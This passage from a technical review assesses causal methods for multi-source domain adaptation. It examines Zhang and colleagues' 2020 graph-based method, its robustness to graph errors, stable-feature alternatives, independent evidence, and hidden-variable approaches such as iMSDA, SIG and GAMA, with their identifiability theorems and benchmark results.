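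More source domains reduce this risk. When a reviewer asked what guarantees the method offers, Zhang and colleagues claimed only asymptotic ones, which hold as the number of domains and the number of examples in each domain grow. The paper has no theorem proving this, and its experiments use at most nine source domains. Zhang and colleagues also said that the method covers a target that is a weighted mixture of the sources, although it may then need supernodes because the modules no longer change independently. The meta-reviewer praised the idea of a mother distribution but "strongly encouraged" a discussion of when the method is sound.

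### Errors in the graph, and the cost of learning it

Two reviewers asked how much accuracy drops when the method learns the wrong graph. In response, the authors ran the simulation with the arrow between X₂ and X₃ reversed. Accuracy fell from 93.1% to 92% with two sources, from 85.4% to 82.4% with four, and from 83.9% to 83.1% with nine. They promised to add these results to the paper, but the October 2020 version does not contain them.

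The drops are small, but reversing the arrow between X₂ and X₃ is also a small error. Both features are children of the label whichever way the arrow points, so the Markov blanket still consists of the same five features. The reversed graph wrongly implies that X₃ is unrelated to X₄ once the label is known. It also implies that the changes in the modules of X₂ and X₃ are independent, although reversing the arrow makes them dependent. A missing arrow could do more damage by removing a useful feature from the blanket.

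In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) measured how much such errors worsened predictions on 3,450 simulated tasks with no shift between training and test data. In every setting they report, leaving out a feature that belongs to the blanket worsened predictions more than adding one that doesn't. The random error from an extra feature shrinks as the data grow, but more data cannot replace the information in a missing one.

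Knowing the true blanket often helped a great deal, reducing the median error by 35% for ridge regression and by 12% for TabPFN, a pretrained network for tabular data. But when Wan and colleagues estimated the blanket with standard algorithms, using only the features in it rarely beat using all the features. With 200 features, one of these algorithms found on average just under half of the true blanket. Wan and colleagues did not test the 2020 method's own graph-learning procedure, but that method also discards every feature outside its estimated blanket, so it could have the same problem.

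Another reviewer noted that the target's graph may differ from the sources' graph and suggested simulating this case. The authors pointed to the reversed-arrow test, but that test doesn't cover it. In that test, the method assumes the wrong graph for all the domains, which share the same true graph, and it can partly compensate by fitting its modules to the source data. If X₅ depended on X₄ only in the target, the method would still use the source version of P(X₅ | Y), with no labelled target data to correct it. The authors have not tested how much such a change would harm performance.

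Learning the graph is also slow. It took about six hours on the Wi-Fi data, which have 69 variables, while training the networks took about 20 minutes. Training on the digit data took about an hour, with no graph learning. The authors argue that the amount of computation depends mostly on the size of the label's Markov blanket, because the method needs only the part of the graph around the label. But they give no times for larger tables, and they list faster inference as future work.

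### Is it safer to use only stable features?

A more cautious strategy is to predict only from features whose relation to the label is the same in every domain. Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, divide a predictor's bias into two parts. Transfer bias arises when the relation between the chosen features and the label changes in the target. Incomplete-information bias arises when the predictor leaves out useful features. A predictor that uses a stable set of features has no transfer bias, so its error in the source domains is a guide to its error in the target, given enough data and a correction for shifts in the features' distribution.

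Their method ranks sets of features by how well they predict the label in the source data. It then goes down the list, using an automated theorem prover to check whether the independences in the data imply that each set is stable. It uses the first set that passes and abstains if none does. The 2020 method never abstains, and it keeps the changing features, which add information but also some risk of transfer bias.

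The better strategy depends on what changes. Magliacane and colleagues assume that the domain does not act directly on the label, which excludes target shift. A change in prevalence changes the probability of disease given a positive result, so the test is not a stable feature, but the 2020 method can still use it. Using only stable features is better when the test itself becomes faulty. If the risk of disease at each age is the same in every clinic, a model that uses only age stays valid however badly the test performs, while the 2020 method still relies on the test unless data from a source clinic show that it can fail.

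Magliacane and colleagues' method is cautious, so it sometimes gives no answer. In simulations with three variables, it answered in 121 of 200 cases. It clearly outperformed ordinary feature selection when the shifts were large, but seemed to do worse when they were small. On measurements from mice with single genes switched off, it gave no answer in 170 of 1,000 cases and did about as well as ordinary feature selection in the rest. It could handle only about seven variables on a laptop.

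*I-SPEC* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2020) needs no target data. The user declares in advance which shifts to guard against, and the method searches for a predictor that is stable under them. This protects against declared shifts of any size, including shifts that no source domain contains, but not against shifts the user fails to declare. In a test on intensive-care data with one kind of simulated shift, a model without this protection did better than *I-SPEC* when the shift was small and worse when it was large.

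Zhang and colleagues include neither of these methods in their experiments, so their argument that adapting the changing features is better than discarding them is based on theory rather than a direct comparison.

### Evidence from other groups

In *DAPDAG*, Li, Tobias and colleagues (2022) ran the 2020 method and compared it with their own method, DAPDAG, which also learns a graph and uses unlabelled data to infer what has changed. Unlike the 2020 method, DAPDAG explains all the changes with one environmental variable, and it trains a single network to estimate that variable directly from a whole dataset. The comparison is in an appendix and uses only simulated regression data. They report a "minor gap" in performance, which their wording suggests favoured the 2020 method, and much shorter training times for DAPDAG when there are many variables.

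If these simulations followed DAPDAG's assumption that a single variable drives all the changes, as the ones with published equations do, they violated the 2020 method's assumption that modules change independently. A small gap would then be mildly encouraging, because the data were not tailored to the 2020 method.

The real-data test in *DAPDAG* is relevant to the general approach, although it leaves out the 2020 method. Li and colleagues took ten studies of heart-failure patients, used each in turn as the target, and predicted whether patients would survive for a year. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random patient who survives above a random patient who dies. DAPDAG beat a pooled neural network in all ten studies, by 0.06 on average. However, CASTLE, which learns a graph but doesn't adjust for the target, beat the pooled network by 0.04, so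 more than half of the gain came without any adaptation. MDAN, the family of methods that Soft-Max belongs to, gained less than 0.01.

In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) ran a larger test on real data of whether causal features transfer better than others. They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with several domains. Models that used all the features were more accurate than models restricted to causes of the label, "without exception", both in the original domain and in new ones. Their accuracy also dropped no more between domains than that of the restricted models. Causal discovery algorithms either failed to run or chose features that did no better than the ones Nastl and Hardt had picked by hand.

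These results are stronger evidence against restricting a model to causes than against the 2020 method, which also uses the label's effects. They still set a demanding standard for the method, because training a plain model on all the features takes much less computation than learning a graph and a set of generative networks.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization (2025)* disputes what the study shows about causal theory. Several supposedly causal features had an unstable relation to the label, while some non-causal features had a stable one and gave the larger models an advantage. On this view, the study shows that the theory's assumptions fail in these datasets, but does not test what happens when they hold. This defends the theory but is little help to users, who have to work with datasets like these.

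Results also depend on the benchmark. In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen and colleagues (2024) argue that a dataset is a fair test of causal methods only if misleading correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new domain. Under milder shifts, a model that relies on such correlations can still outperform a causal one. Magliacane and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations.

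Nastl and Hardt studied domain generalization, in which a model gets no data from the new domain before it is tested. Their results therefore don't show whether an adaptive method with unlabelled target data would have beaten the plain models. The heart-failure studies suggest a modest gain from adaptation, but there still seems to be no independent test of the 2020 method itself under real shifts.

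## Can the approach handle images, where the relevant variables are hidden?

The 2020 method suits data in which each feature has its own meaning, such as a signal strength or a cell marker. But no single pixel in a photograph has a stable relation to a label such as "horse", because a pixel that shows the horse's head may show the sky if the horse stands slightly further to the left. A change in lighting also alters thousands of pixels together, which conflicts with the assumption that modules change independently. Merging all the pixels into a supernode, as in the 2020 digit tests, avoids both problems, but the graph then has only one arrow, from the label to the image, and a single generator has to model the whole image.

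Zhang's later work with various coauthors therefore assumes that a modest number of hidden variables, Z, generate the image:

X = g(Z).

The function g is the same in every domain and is invertible, so each image determines its hidden variables. The graph and the change variables now apply to Z and the label instead of the pixels.

Hidden variables are difficult to identify because different sets of them can produce the same images. Suppose there are two independent hidden variables, both normal with variance 1. If we rotate their axes by 45°, the new pair is also independent with variance 1, so we cannot tell from the data which pair is real. Now suppose the first variable has variance 4 in another domain. The original pair is still independent there, but the rotated pair has a correlation of 0.6. If we know that the true variables are independent, we can use the second domain to rule out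 the rotated pair.

### What the earlier methods assumed

In *Data-Driven Approach to Multiple-Source Domain Adaptation*, Stojanov, Gong and colleagues (2019) showed how to describe changes in a complicated distribution with a few numbers, though they did not yet learn hidden variables. Their method represents each class's feature distribution in each source domain as a point, then finds the directions in which these points differ. It looks for class distributions that vary only in those directions and together reproduce the distribution of the target's unlabelled features. In theory, this works if the label causes the features, only a few parameters change, there are enough source domains, and the classes satisfy a linear independence condition like the one for G-DAN. In one test, where the target digits were rotated by at least 36° from any source, the method distinguished 4s from 9s with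 65.8% accuracy, compared with 58.0% for the best of six rivals and 50% for guessing.

A popular alternative in deep learning is to train an encoder, a network that turns images into features with the same distribution in every domain. In *Domain Adaptation with Invariant Representation Learning* (2021), Stojanov, Li and colleagues proved that this can fail if the encoder isn't given the domain of each example. If the same measurements indicate one class in the source and another in the target, a classifier that classifies them correctly in the source must misclassify them in the target. Their encoder therefore takes θ as an extra input, and training limits how much θ can alter the data. They assume that P(Y) stays the same. In a simulation with this kind of conflict, their method reached 87% accuracy, compared with 58% for a standard encoder. They note that images suffer less from this problem,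 because properties such as brightness often reveal the domain.

Kong and colleagues went further in 2022 with iMSDA, proving when a network can recover the hidden variables themselves. They divide these into content, whose distribution is the same in every domain, and style, whose distribution varies. The method assumes that a domain can stretch or compress the scale of a style variable but not reorder its values. It can therefore convert style to a common scale and use it for prediction. The proof requires hidden variables that are independent within each domain, label proportions that stay fixed across domains, and 2s + 1 sufficiently different domains for s style variables.

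*Subspace Identification for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2023) relaxed several of these conditions. Its method, SIG, requires the learned style variables together to contain the information in each true one, but doesn't need to recover each one separately. In the basic case this takes only s + 1 domains. SIG also allows the label proportions to change, but it still assumes that the hidden variables are independent given the domain and the label, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation.

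### Why the Markov blanket is not enough

Ng and colleagues dropped this independence assumption in their General Approach for Multi-source domain Adaptation (GAMA), published at ICML in 2025. In GAMA, the hidden variables can influence one another, and any of their modules can change. Ng and colleagues suggest that in a picture of a horse, defining features such as the head are parents of the label, while a saddle is a child. Parts of the background may be spouses of the label or have no bearing on it.

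Learning the label's Markov blanket isn't enough for domain adaptation, even though the blanket contains everything useful for predicting the label within a domain. Ng and colleagues use target shift to show why, and the medical example illustrates their point with one variable, since the blanket of the disease is just the test result. A positive result means a 50% chance of disease if the test result is a child of the label and only the prevalence has changed, but 90% if it is a parent and P(Y | X) has stayed the same. Someone who knows the blanket but not whether the test result is a parent or a child can't choose between these answers.

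GAMA therefore separates the blanket into parents, children and spouses. The prediction then follows from

P(Y | X) ∝ P(children | Y, spouses) · P(Y | parents).

Suppose age is a parent of disease, and 30% of older patients in the target clinic are sick. If an older patient tests positive, the product is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for "sick" and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for "healthy", so the chance of disease is 0.27 / 0.34, or 79%. Each factor can change between domains and has its own change variable.

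The formula doesn't require the exact hidden variables, because re-expressing a whole group through an invertible transformation multiplies every label's product by the same factor, which cancels. The derivation assumes that the spouses provide no further information about the label once we know its parents. This assumption fails if a spouse is an indirect effect of the label.

### The three theorems

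Under the conditions of Theorem 1, the learned blanket as a whole is an invertible transformation of the true one, so it contains the same information. The main condition is that the domains differ in enough ways. The number of domains needed depends on the Markov network, an undirected graph that links two variables if they remain dependent given all the others. With n hidden variables and |M| edges in this network, the theorem requires 2n + |M| + 1 domains whose changes are linearly independent. The relation between the label and its blanket must also vary enough across combinations of domain and class. In addition, effects must not cancel out and hide a dependence, and the learned network must have as few edges as possible.

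Theorem 2 divides the blanket into parents, children and spouses, and needs one more assumption. Ng and colleagues call one variable an "intimate neighbor" of another if it is linked to that variable and to all of that variable's other neighbours. The two variables are hard to disentangle, so the theorem requires them to be in the same group. For example, a child must not have a spouse as its intimate neighbour.

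The simplest graph with a spouse violates this assumption, which Ng and colleagues consider mild. In that graph, the label and the spouse both point to a child, and neither the child nor the spouse has other neighbours. The Markov network then links all three to one another, which makes the child and the spouse intimate neighbours. In the seven-feature graph from the 2020 paper, X₂ and its other parent X₄ are not intimate neighbours, because X₂ is also linked to X₃ and X₄ to X₆.

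Theorem 2 also guarantees only that a correct division of the learned variables into parents and children exists. It gives no procedure for finding this division, although the choice between 50% and 90% in the medical example depends on it.

Theorem 3 covers the unlabelled target domain, taking the three groups as given. It assumes that only a few parameters of P(children | Y, spouses) change and that there are enough source domains to learn how they change, though it doesn't specify how many are enough. It also applies the linear independence condition from the 2019 paper to the children. If a model then matches how the children depend on the parents and spouses in the target domain, both factors of the prediction formula must be correct. The linear independence condition still excludes a positive-or-negative test whose accuracy can change, so learning hidden variables does not resolve that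 ambiguity.

### From the theorems to a network

GAMA uses three variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE has an encoder that turns data into a set of numbers and a decoder that reconstructs the data from them. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate and, usually, to keep the numbers close to a simple distribution.

1. The first VAE starts from the output of ResNet, a pretrained image network, and produces four blocks of hidden variables: parents, children, spouses and everything else.
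2. The second VAE predicts the label from the parents and θ_Y, the change variable of the label's module.
3. The third VAE predicts the children from the label, the spouses and θ_ch, the change variable of the children's modules.

A small classifier then makes the final prediction from the parents, children, spouses and both change variables. It has to learn how to combine them because GAMA doesn't apply the prediction formula directly.

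GAMA keeps the 2020 idea of modelling what changes, but drops the mother distribution. Like the 2018 networks, it learns one value of θ for each domain instead of averaging over the values that remain plausible. It also follows its own theory only loosely. The user sets the size of each block in advance, and the training loss does not penalize the number of edges, although Theorems 1 and 2 require the learned network to have as few edges as possible.

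### Results on two benchmarks

Ng and colleagues tested GAMA on Office-Home, which contains images of everyday objects in four styles, and PACS, which contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each domain served in turn as the target, with the other three as sources. GAMA's scores are averages over three random seeds, and the other methods' scores come from earlier work. The table also includes SIG, which Ng and colleagues cite but leave out of their comparison. Here s is the number of style variables and n is the total number of hidden variables.

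| Method | Can hidden variables depend on each other? | Can label proportions change? | Domains required | Office-Home (%) | PACS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | – | 68.8 | 76.6 |
| iMSDA | No | No | 2s + 1 | 76.2 | 93.5 |
| SIG | No | Yes | s + 1 (basic case) | 77.8 | 93.9 |
| GAMA | Yes | Yes | 2n + \|M\| + 1 | 77.3 | 93.7 |

GAMA beat iMSDA in all four Office-Home domains, by 0.4 to 1.4 points. Its lead on PACS is too small to mean much. SIG did slightly better than GAMA on both benchmarks with the same types of ResNet, so GAMA's more general theory has not yet led to higher accuracy. That generality may not help on these benchmarks, and a test that deliberately varied the label proportions would be more informative.

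Tuning could also explain some of GAMA's lead over iMSDA. GAMA's five loss weights have different values for each target domain, whereas Kong and colleagues used one setting for each benchmark. A user without target labels has no direct way to find the best weights for a new target. When Kong and colleagues gave iMSDA two style variables instead of four, its PACS average fell from 93.5% to 92.7%, a much bigger difference than GAMA's lead.

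Ng and colleagues also removed parts of GAMA to see what they contributed. Without the losses that help to estimate θ, accuracy on Office-Home fell by 1.3 points, to 76.0%, which is some evidence that modelling the changes helps. Removing all the VAE losses gave 75.9%. This is surprisingly high because, according to the published loss formula, the remaining model is trained only on labelled source images, yet it beats the network without adaptation by 7 points. Most of GAMA's 8.5-point gain therefore seems to come from something other than its model of hidden variables.

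Kong and colleagues' ablation of iMSDA suggests a possible explanation. On Office-Home, a loss that rewards confident predictions on target images raised accuracy from 67.2% to 75.8%, and modeling the hidden variables added only another 0.4 points. GAMA's published loss has no term rewarding confident predictions, so the source of its gain remains unclear.

### Far fewer domains than the theory requires

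Theorem 1 requires 2 × 4 + 4 + 1 = 13 domains for four hidden variables with four edges between them. Each benchmark has three source domains, enough for only one hidden variable. Ng and colleagues don't report how many hidden variables GAMA used, but iMSDA used 128 on Office-Home, which would require at least 257 domains.

The condition is sufficient, but Ng and colleagues do not show that it is necessary, so GAMA may still find useful groups with fewer domains. In simulations of the earlier methods, where the true hidden variables are known, performance declined gradually as domains were removed. With two style variables, iMSDA's theory requires five domains. The method's average recovery score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.88 with nine domains, 0.77 with five and 0.63 with three. SIG's theory requires three domains in the same case. SIG's accuracy on a two-class task was 99.8% with five or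 more domains, roughly 90% with three or four, and 60% with two.

Ng and colleagues report no such simulation for GAMA. Nobody knows the true hidden variables behind the benchmark images, so a high score there can't show that GAMA has found the label's parents, children and spouses rather than some other useful features.

It is also unclear how well the approach scales. Li and colleagues tested SIG on DomainNet, a harder benchmark with six domains, where it reached 53.0%, compared with 47.5% for iMSDA. Ng and colleagues leave larger datasets, video, speech and text to future work. They compare GAMA with methods from 2023 or earlier, and build it on ResNet, a design published in 2016. Their results therefore don't show whether modelling θ would still improve accuracy on top of the much larger pretrained models now in use.
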